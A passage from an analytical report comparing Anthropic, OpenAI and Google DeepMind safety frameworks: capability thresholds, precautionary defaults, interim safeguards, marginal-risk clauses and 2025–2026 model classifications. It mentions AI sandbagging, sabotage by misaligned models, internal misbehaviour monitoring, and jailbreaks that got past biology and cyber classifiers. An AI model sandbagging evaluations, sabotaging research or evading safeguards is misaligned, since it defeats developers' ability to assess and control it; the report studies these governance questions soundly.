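That last requirement is worded more strictly than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI promises not to deploy models that "reach" the High threshold without sufficient safeguards, and doesn't limit the promise to models it has *determined* to be High. Under the literal wording, OpenAI would break its promise if it released a High model without those safeguards because it honestly misjudged the model to be below the threshold. In practice, nobody can tell whether OpenAI is keeping the promise while the model's abilities are uncertain.

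OpenAI is more cautious about Critical, its top threshold. It must add safeguards during development both to models that have reached this level and to models that it forecasts will reach it. However, its Safety Advisory Group can choose when to order deep dives on models that appear to be approaching Critical, so it can take longer to settle whether a model has reached the level where a mistake could do the most damage.

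OpenAI lists assuming a conservative upper bound on a model's capabilities as a "potential response" to sandbagging, an ability that it is still researching. This response would err on the side of safety, but it isn't a firm rule, and OpenAI would have to suspect sandbagging before using it.

In April 2025, AI Lab Watch objected that the framework wasn't "much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally didn't state how much assurance its safeguards had to provide. Capability findings have the same problem, because OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" and doesn't specify how confident the advisory group must be before it decides that a model is below a threshold.

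### Does OpenAI promise to be cautious?

OpenAI came closer to describing a precautionary default in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it published to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

In the newer document, OpenAI reports that it has "treated models as crossing a capability threshold" when it couldn't rule out that they had. It did this "out of an abundance of caution", even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

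This statement could describe past decisions or make a promise about future ones. The context gives some support for reading it as a promise, because it appears in the section on how OpenAI decides whether a risk is acceptable, as an example of the "appropriate safety margins" it uses. A reader could reasonably expect OpenAI to treat the next model with uncertain capabilities the same way.

But the wording reads more like a description of what OpenAI has done than a promise. OpenAI uses the past tense and introduces the statement with "for example", and "an abundance of caution" suggests that it thought it was doing more than it had to. Anthropic's old policy did make a promise, because it said what the company *would* do. OpenAI commits itself only to appropriate margins and decides what is appropriate, so it could treat the next uncertain model as below the threshold without contradicting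 the document.

The document has a firmer requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If a capability finding is inconclusive, OpenAI would have to explain why it can accept the uncertainty. This puts some of the burden of proof on OpenAI, though writing a justification is easier than showing that a model is far below a threshold.

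OpenAI used precautionary language again in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* stated that the company "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This is further evidence of OpenAI's practice, but it doesn't make that practice a rule.

OpenAI may adopt a rule on when training can continue. Constantin reported later that month that OpenAI had decided its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, continues. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that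 aviation and nuclear companies use. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. If it adopted the requirement, it would have to make an argument about risk before continuing training, rather than continuing unless it found danger.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it runs early-warning tests with a lower *alert threshold*, which a model should reach before the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which Google's internal governance bodies review and approve.

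This approach deals with some of the uncertainty in advance, because the developer doesn't have to measure exactly when a model becomes dangerous as long as the alert comes early enough. But an alert leads to a closer look and doesn't by itself classify the model as having crossed the threshold. If the closer look is also inconclusive, someone still has to decide what to do.

A wider gap between the alert level and the critical level gives the company more warning. In a hypothetical case, the alert is set at a test score of 60 and the critical level corresponds to a score of 80. If each new model scores about 10 points higher than the last, the company gets roughly two generations of warning. If one model jumps from 55 to 85, the alert goes off only after the model has passed the critical level. A real critical level may not correspond to any particular test score, which makes it harder to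 know whether the gap is large enough.

### A fixed default or case-by-case judgment

The simplest argument for a fixed precautionary default is that it settles how to treat a model with inconclusive test results before a launch is at stake. The executives who judge such a model also have commercial reasons to release it. If the policy already requires them to treat the model as dangerous, they need evidence to relax the safeguards, not just a hopeful interpretation of the tests. A fixed default also makes it easier for outsiders to check whether the company followed its policy.

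A default can also affect whether a developer looks for better evidence. Suppose Heron will be in use for a year and its extra safeguards cost the developer 1 unit a month. A laboratory trial would cost 3 units, take four months and have an 80% chance of clearing the model.

Under a precautionary default, clearing Heron would save the developer 8 units over the remaining eight months. The trial has an 80% chance of clearing it, so the expected saving is 0.8 × 8, or 6.4 units, and the trial costs only 3. A developer that cared only about its own costs would run it. If Heron instead keeps its ordinary safeguards until somebody proves that it is dangerous, the same developer has no reason to pay for the trial, because it would be spending 3 units for a 20% chance of having to spend another 8.

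The incentive to run the trial disappears if models are replaced quickly. If Heron will be in use for only six months, a successful trial saves 2 units, and the expected saving of 1.6 is less than the trial's cost. Anthropic's long studies ran into this problem. The precautionary default still has an advantage, because Heron has the stronger safeguards even if nobody runs the trial.

Anthropic also credits its old policy with pushing it to build better safeguards. It developed increasingly accurate classifiers for dangerous biology and chemistry requests to meet the ASL-3 standard. This is the company's own account, and it might have built the classifiers anyway, but one would expect this effect from a rule that makes safeguards a condition of release.

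The case for using judgment instead of a fixed default is strongest when the required safeguards don't exist, because the default could then stop a project for a long time on weak evidence. A company in that position has a strong incentive to weaken or abandon the rule, and a strict rule may offer little protection if the company does so the first time the rule would cause a long delay.

People using their judgment can also be stricter than a written rule. Under version 2.2, if a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until the stronger safeguards were in place. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A rule written in advance might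 not have called for a pause at the right time.

But the result of a judgment call depends on who makes it and whether they have to make it. A developer could use a fixed default where safeguards are already available, since a wrong default would then have fairly minor consequences. Where safeguards aren't available, it could leave the decision to named people but require them to decide by a certain date and publish their reasons. Each policy compared below has parts of this arrangement.

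| Policy | What the developer has to show | What happens if the finding is inconclusive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | That the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | It treats the model as having crossed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Its reasoning about risks and benefits, in regular Risk Reports | No general default; several duties wait for a finding | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and Trust approval in some cases |
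| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | That safeguards are sufficient, if the model has reached the High or Critical threshold | The advisory group can ask for more research, with no deadline or interim classification | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Why the model's risks are acceptable, in writing | "Appropriate" safety margins, which have included treating models as having crossed | As in the Preparedness Framework |
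| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | How close the model is to the critical level, once it sets off an alert | A response plan based on that assessment | Google's internal governance bodies |

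## What the policies say when safeguards are not ready

A developer that decides to treat Heron as dangerous needs safeguards that may not be ready. Its classifiers may miss too many dangerous requests, or its security team may need another year before it can stop a skilled thief. The developer can use temporary substitutes, hold the model back, or stop work on it. It can also argue that Heron adds little to the danger from competitors' models, or rewrite the requirement. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed for all five options.

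### Deciding whether safeguards are good enough

Judging safeguards can be as hard as judging capabilities. Under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic had to show that attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from a model, and that it would quickly find and fix *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. But Anthropic didn't specify how long its testers should spend attacking the model or what would count as a pass, because it reasoned that the right standard depended on other things, such as how fast it could respond to a new jailbreak.

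People who have tried to break these safeguards disagree about how strong they are. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led that year's rewrite of Anthropic's policy, counts resistance to jailbreaks as a partial success of the old policy. A commenter replied that roughly ten hours of effort would jailbreak any model. Another commenter pointed out that the example cited in support involved a chemical weapon, not a biological one, and a researcher who had worked on that example confirmed this. The researcher's team later got past the biology filters too, but that took about 40 hours, and the team reported the weakness and got it fixed. Forty hours is a serious obstacle for an amateur but a small one for a well-funded group, so how strong the safeguards are depends on which attacker the developer is worried about.

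Under its old policy, Anthropic would restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that its safeguards met the standard. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to be "confident" in the safeguards before it recommends deployment. Otherwise it can ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions for the release. OpenAI sets no confidence standard for finding that a model is below a threshold.

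### Temporary substitutes and withdrawal

Version 2.2 also covered the case where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't implement immediately. The company promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

Anthropic would start with interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve any measure that gave "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard but was faster or simpler to set up. For a model already in use, they might block some answers, send certain subjects to a less capable model, or make the automated monitoring more sensitive. They might protect the model's weights by moving them to an isolated network used for nothing else. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that disrupted customers least.

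If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. The model could return once the company met the ASL-3 deployment standard. If the problem was security, Anthropic would delete the weights.

The developer would also pause training of any other model that was at least as capable, measured by effective compute, until the developer's security met the standard. Only the security standard mattered for training. This makes sense because a model in training has no outside users, but its weights could be stolen.

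A week after launching Heron, the developer might find that its biology classifiers aren't ready. It could send every virology question to Heron's weaker predecessor and leave the rest of the service unchanged. If users found ways to disguise virology questions, the developer would have to take Heron offline and bring the predecessor back.

These steps are specific, and outsiders could at least see whether a model had been withdrawn. The weak point is the first step, because two executives decided whether the temporary safeguards were as good as the permanent ones. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but did not need approval from either. The policy set no date by which the permanent safeguards had to replace the temporary ones. Deleting a finished model's weights would destroy very expensive work, so the executives would have had a strong reason to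 find the temporary safeguards adequate. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the stronger restrictions.

The steps also applied only to ASL-3. For higher thresholds, Anthropic promised to describe the necessary safeguards before it trained or deployed any model that reached those thresholds.

Version 3.4, the July 2026 policy, has no such sequence. Instead, Anthropic commits either to follow the safeguards described in its latest Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures from them. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so the public might not learn of a temporary gap in the safeguards until well after it opened.

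### OpenAI's rules for stopping

OpenAI's rule for High models mostly restricts their release. OpenAI can keep developing such a model if security is good enough. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For a model that is High in AI self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls.

At the Critical level, the framework calls for a halt to further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this would let development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which is much easier than putting them in place. For example, if OpenAI took a day to specify that a Critical model must run only on machines with no internet connection, and then needed six months to build those machines, development could resume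 after the first day.

Another part of the framework closes most of this gap by requiring Critical models to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI would therefore have to show that the risk was under control for those six months as well, but through the ordinary process, in which the chief executive has the final say. The 2023 framework was stricter in this respect because OpenAI had to judge a model by its risk grade *after* safeguards, and writing down a standard wouldn't have changed that grade.

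OpenAI also doesn't specify in the halt clause whether a halt would cover only the Critical model or also other models of similar ability, or whether staff could keep using the model while development was on hold. Anthropic's 2025 rule on training at least settled which models it covered.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI planned another update before any of its models became Critical, which it expected would answer some of these questions. But the rewrite was still under way in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the old version, with stronger safeguards.

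OpenAI's later documents add some detail. In August 2026, the company acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally had made its work on safeguards at every stage of training more urgent. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists safeguards by stage: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. This list helps specify a standard, but someone still has to decide whether the measures are sufficient.

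An early enough warning can make a halt unnecessary, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds may give the company time to build safeguards.

### Lowering safeguards because a competitor has

A *marginal-risk clause* lets a developer consider how much danger its model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. This reasoning is sound in some cases. If an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, safeguards on Heron may stop very few attacks while still hindering legitimate biologists.

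OpenAI can lower its safeguards in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer's High or Critical system lacks comparable ones. It must also meet three conditions:

- It has to judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It has to acknowledge the change publicly.
- It has to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

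The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. But if the competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective.

The first condition depends on what counts as meaningful. Suppose a reckless company's model creates 100 units of expected harm a year. Each of five other developers would add 1 unit with full safeguards or 5 units with weaker ones. Each could reasonably think that 4 extra units on top of 100 don't matter much. If all five reason this way, together they add 25 units instead of 5.

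OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to that step, so competitors' weak safeguards could influence an ordinary decision without a public acknowledgement.

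Anthropic had a similar provision in a footnote to its 2025 policy, and version 3.4 has a fuller one.

| Policy | When the developer can rely on competitors' risk | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | It has confirmed that another developer's High or Critical system lacks comparable safeguards | Meet the three conditions above |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Another developer has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |
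| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | It judges the industry-wide risk to be high and bases its case for going ahead partly on marginal risk | Compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation; get board and Trust approval if the argument plays a major role |

Anthropic's 2025 footnote was looser than OpenAI's clause because it could apply before the competitor had crossed the threshold and didn't require Anthropic to stay ahead of that competitor. The 2026 version requires the company to explain more, and Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

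### The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause

The 2025 footnote was an exception to a general rule that Anthropic wouldn't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that rule in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the old policy contained a commitment to pause and call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

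The change matters most at the highest thresholds. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress needed at least enough security to stop states from stealing it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development work, improve its alignment and jailbreak tests, and publish the results with outside review. Security against theft by states has moved to the list of recommendations for the whole industry, as have internal controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model.

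Anthropic's public reason was that pausing alone would be dangerous if less careful companies carried on. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for the company, made a more detailed case. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the highest thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protections in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He expected a pause to help competitors raise money and hire, and to make Anthropic look alarmist because it couldn't yet prove the danger to outsiders.

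Karnofsky also argued that the commitment was distorting Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds could have done enormous damage to the company, so staff were under great pressure to find that it hadn't. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. Staff also found it hard to plan for goals that seemed out of reach. He prefers ambitious but achievable targets, which Anthropic now sets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company publicly grades its progress on these goals but doesn't promise to delay a model if it misses them.

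This is a strong argument against rules that nobody can follow. The point about distorted judgment is less conclusive, because any rule that affects a company's decisions creates some pressure to avoid triggering it. Removing the penalty makes it easier for a company to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also reduces the consequences of doing so.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that the new policy contains no commitments, "only statements of intent". He argued that a commitment that depends on what others do should be presented that way from the start. He thought Anthropic's record of treating broken commitments as serious had been good for safety, and he regretted losing it. But he preferred an open change to pretending the experiment was still working.

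A commenter on Karnofsky's post went further and called the change a broken promise. Anthropic employees had told the commenter more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had dismissed people who pointed out that Anthropic could revise it. Other people had relied on the policy too. Some who thought it was important for American companies to stay ahead of China assumed that Anthropic would be able to stop China from stealing its models, because it had committed to that. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, one of the people the commenter quoted, replied that he had been explaining when the policy called for a pause, not claiming that the policy would never change.

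Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment, though the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Because Anthropic could revise it, the policy was binding only to the extent that revising it was difficult. It was somewhat difficult, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, but people outside the company had reason to think it would be much harder.

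In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it considered this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it, and said that this had already been true in February. The current version adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases that its specific commitments don't cover. Anthropic used this freedom in November 2026, when it paused releases of new advanced models. However, a decision not to pause in such cases wouldn't break the policy.

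### Anthropic's three competitor scenarios

Anthropic kept some duties to delay, but they depend on its competitors. An appendix to its current policy describes three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crosses only a biology threshold wouldn't trigger either of those two.

If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will do so soon, its policy requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it starts six months ahead and its competitors keep working, the rule can therefore delay it for at most about six months, even if the safeguards are unfinished.

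If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, as far as it can tell. It must delay its own highly capable models until it does.

**A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could introduce it at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up but doesn't necessarily have to delay anything. This scenario isn't limited to highly capable models.

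In the first two scenarios, Anthropic does not have to delay if it is uncertain about its competitors, whereas under its old rule on capabilities, uncertainty about a model led to stronger safeguards.

The required evidence would also be hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors and is 90% sure that each one has strong safety measures. If those judgments are independent, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which few people would call strong evidence. The same arithmetic applies to showing that none of the four is close behind. Neither scenario covers the case where several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite.

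Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. Karnofsky defends the high bar by arguing that companies know little about each other's safeguards, and even less about models that competitors use only internally. If Anthropic had to pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were behaving well, it could be forced into a very damaging delay that nobody thought was useful. He sees the scenarios mainly as a way to signal intentions and expects them to have fairly small effects, good or bad. They could matter more if other companies made similar commitments and offered each other evidence that they were keeping them.

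Some of the pressure that Karnofsky described also remains. Both duties to delay depend first on a judgment that Anthropic has a highly capable model or will soon have one. In November 2026, Anthropic found that it had met the automated research threshold. That finding, which was partly a forecast, might satisfy this condition in the first scenario. A delay would then depend on whether Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close.

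### Changing the requirement

A developer can also close the gap between its safeguards and its policy by changing the policy. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, days before first applying it to a model, and described the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The list of attackers the standard covered still included "internal employees", but this now meant only employees without such access.

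Anthropic's stated reason was that the dangers in question didn't call for protection against employees who could steal a model. For biological weapons, it worried mainly that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards, and it thought a jailbreak that worked on many questions was more likely to lead to that than theft. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, so they didn't change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require theft.

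The argument about sabotage is convincing, but the one about biology is weaker. An employee who stole the weights could publish them, and then many people *would* have a model without safeguards. Anthropic may be right that this is less likely than a jailbreak, but a leak would be much harder to fix because the company can't recall published weights the way it can patch a jailbreak.

The timing also raises the suspicion that Anthropic lowered the standard because it couldn't meet it. Karnofsky's account gives this some support. He recalls that people disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant that even skilled employees with authorised access shouldn't be able to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover sophisticated insiders. He thinks Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without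 some of the main security measures it had introduced, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He doesn't say that difficulty meeting the standard led to the change. The commenter who accused Anthropic of breaking a promise also said that some of its security commitments, including parts of the ASL-3 standard, were never achievable.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped another commitment, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds don't fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It could therefore start using ASL-3 models without having decided how to tell when they needed ASL-4.

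Anthropic published both changes and its reasons for them, so outsiders could judge them. Outsiders may have less time to judge future changes, because version 2.2 required the company to publish a new policy before any changes took effect, while version 3.4 lets it publish the policy on the day it takes effect.

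## How developers classified uncertain models in practice, 2025–2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes treated a model as dangerous without proof, and sometimes cleared one while admitting serious doubts. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent stronger biology safeguards because they couldn't be sure the models were safe without them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex stronger cybersecurity safeguards in February 2026 for the same reason. Over much the same period, Anthropic decided that several of its models were below its thresholds for automating AI research and for the most advanced biological weapons work, though it found both decisions difficult.

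### Precaution in biology

Anthropic decided to strengthen the safeguards on its next top model before it knew whether the model would need them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the lower biology threshold to run under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the new protections running before they were required and expected to need time to improve them.

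Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stronger ASL-3 protections while it was still studying whether the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the biology tests, and some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic ruled out a need for ASL-4 and said it might return to ASL-2 if Opus 4 turned out to be below the ASL-3 threshold.

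The main new protection was a set of classifiers, which Anthropic expected to add only a moderate amount of computation. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to report jailbreaks and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

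Anthropic presented Opus 4's stronger safeguards as a precaution that its policy allowed. But the policy required them by default for a model whose status was this unsettled, so the precaution was less voluntary than it sounded. The default still worked as intended, since users got the model without waiting for a final answer about its abilities, and the stronger safeguards were in place from the first day.

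Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It followed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to treat the system as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

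The test results were mixed. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent beat OpenAI's earlier models but scored below the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. On virology questions, it did no better than the earlier models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a bigger improvement on work that involves searching many sources. It picked ten very hard questions that depend on literature searches and that OpenAI's o3 usually gets wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

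OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that rarely refused requests. The experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could still make a semi-experienced person lose months of work. SecureBio's testing went wrong partway through, when the system began answering after one short burst of reasoning instead of a long search, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's.

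OpenAI argued for caution because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and a series of minor improvements could carry a model across it without any one of them looking important. This is a sensible answer to the "frog-boiling" problem that Anthropic had described, but it doesn't fully explain why OpenAI applied this caution to ChatGPT agent in July and not to o3 in April. The reason may have been ChatGPT agent's skill at gathering scattered information. It may also have mattered that the safeguards were ready, after more than a year of work on biological risks.

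Those safeguards covered all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. One classifier identified biology-related content, and a second model checked whether it was dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught about 84% of the content it should have flagged, and about a third of its flags were false alarms. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that releasing the system without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous (Fortune, 2025).

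The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI gave nearly the same explanation when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, and it still classified new models this way in February 2026. Extending existing safeguards to another model presumably takes much less work than building them, so OpenAI had little reason to reconsider the classification for each model.

### OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity

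OpenAI used a more mechanical rule for cybersecurity. It studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding serious weaknesses in software, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It matched each skill to a benchmark and set a "canary threshold" for each benchmark. A model had to pass all three thresholds to be classified as High, but passing them was not enough, because the benchmarks were easier than attacking a well-defended target.

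GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first to pass all three. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it couldn't be certain the model was High but couldn't rule it out either, so it would treat the model as High.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly in simulated attacks on computer networks, succeeding in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counted a scenario as a success if the model completed it at least once in 16 tries. The two models did equally well on professional-level hacking puzzles.

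The score on the consistency benchmark rose only from 87% to 90%. In its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, OpenAI had classified GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable but not High, and it later explained that the model hadn't been consistent enough. OpenAI ran each of the benchmark's 34 challenges three times, so the difference between the two models is about three attempts out of 102. If this benchmark kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the High threshold, chance variation in a few runs could have changed its classification.

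Outside testing also left room for doubt. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of its network attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but slightly fewer of its challenges on finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It completed none of the scenarios in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called the High classification "a conservative deployment posture". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported.

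OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and monitored its use with a two-stage system like the one for biology. The company also sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model and required heavy users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. Other logged-in users could use those functions by default.

These safeguards had known weaknesses. On difficult examples, the monitor caught 78% of the prompts and 89% of the answers it should have flagged, and most of its flags were false alarms. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking an earlier version found six jailbreaks that worked on every test request. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the testers' jailbreaks, because the monitor was only one of several protections and the company planned to fix the gaps.

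OpenAI was less cautious about using GPT-5.3-Codex inside the company. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that its internal monitoring, which reviewed sessions only afterwards, wouldn't meet the standard for these safeguards. But it said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

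OpenAI had no robust test of long-term autonomy and relied on indirect measures. It had treated uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as enough reason to apply safeguards to the public release, but it did not treat uncertainty about autonomy the same way for internal use. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that the model was inclined to misbehave or had the necessary autonomy. Its reading of the framework later led to an allegation that it had broken the law.

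### The AI research threshold and the staff surveys

In November 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.5 could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If it could, the policy at the time required two safeguards. One was ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had. The other was a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing *misaligned* goals (goals its developers didn't intend) and explaining how Anthropic had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

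Opus 4.5 only just reached the test scores at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. The company therefore also relied on a survey of 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of them believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold.

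Anthropic also promised to write a *sabotage risk report* for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Each report would meet the policy's standard for the written case required above the threshold, so Anthropic would comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". It didn't prepare a full report for Opus 4.5. It had already published one for Opus 4, and after a preliminary audit of Opus 4.5's behaviour, it strongly believed it could make at least as good an argument for the newer model.

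By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests. One test required a model to speed up machine-learning code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with experimental supporting software, more than twice its best result with the standard setup. This suggested that better tools might reveal more ability than the usual tests had shown. Under time pressure, Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to find and fix problems in the tests, and it recognised that this practice could be risky if a future model were misaligned.

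Anthropic's decision about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on another staff survey. It asked 16 technical employees whether there was a better than even chance that, with three months of work on supporting software, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. This time it included people from a wider range of jobs, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate.

Of the 16 people who answered, eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had also given answers that seemed to contradict their view, such as doubting that Opus 4.6 could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and found that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

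METR later pointed out several problems with the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five people in the follow-up had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have ticked that box even if they had each thought the chance was 40%, which would have been a very weak basis for ruling anything out.

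Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers suggested more risk, though some of the other eleven might have misunderstood the question too. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it thought a direct conversation could push people towards safer answers. Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to decide on the model's safety level.

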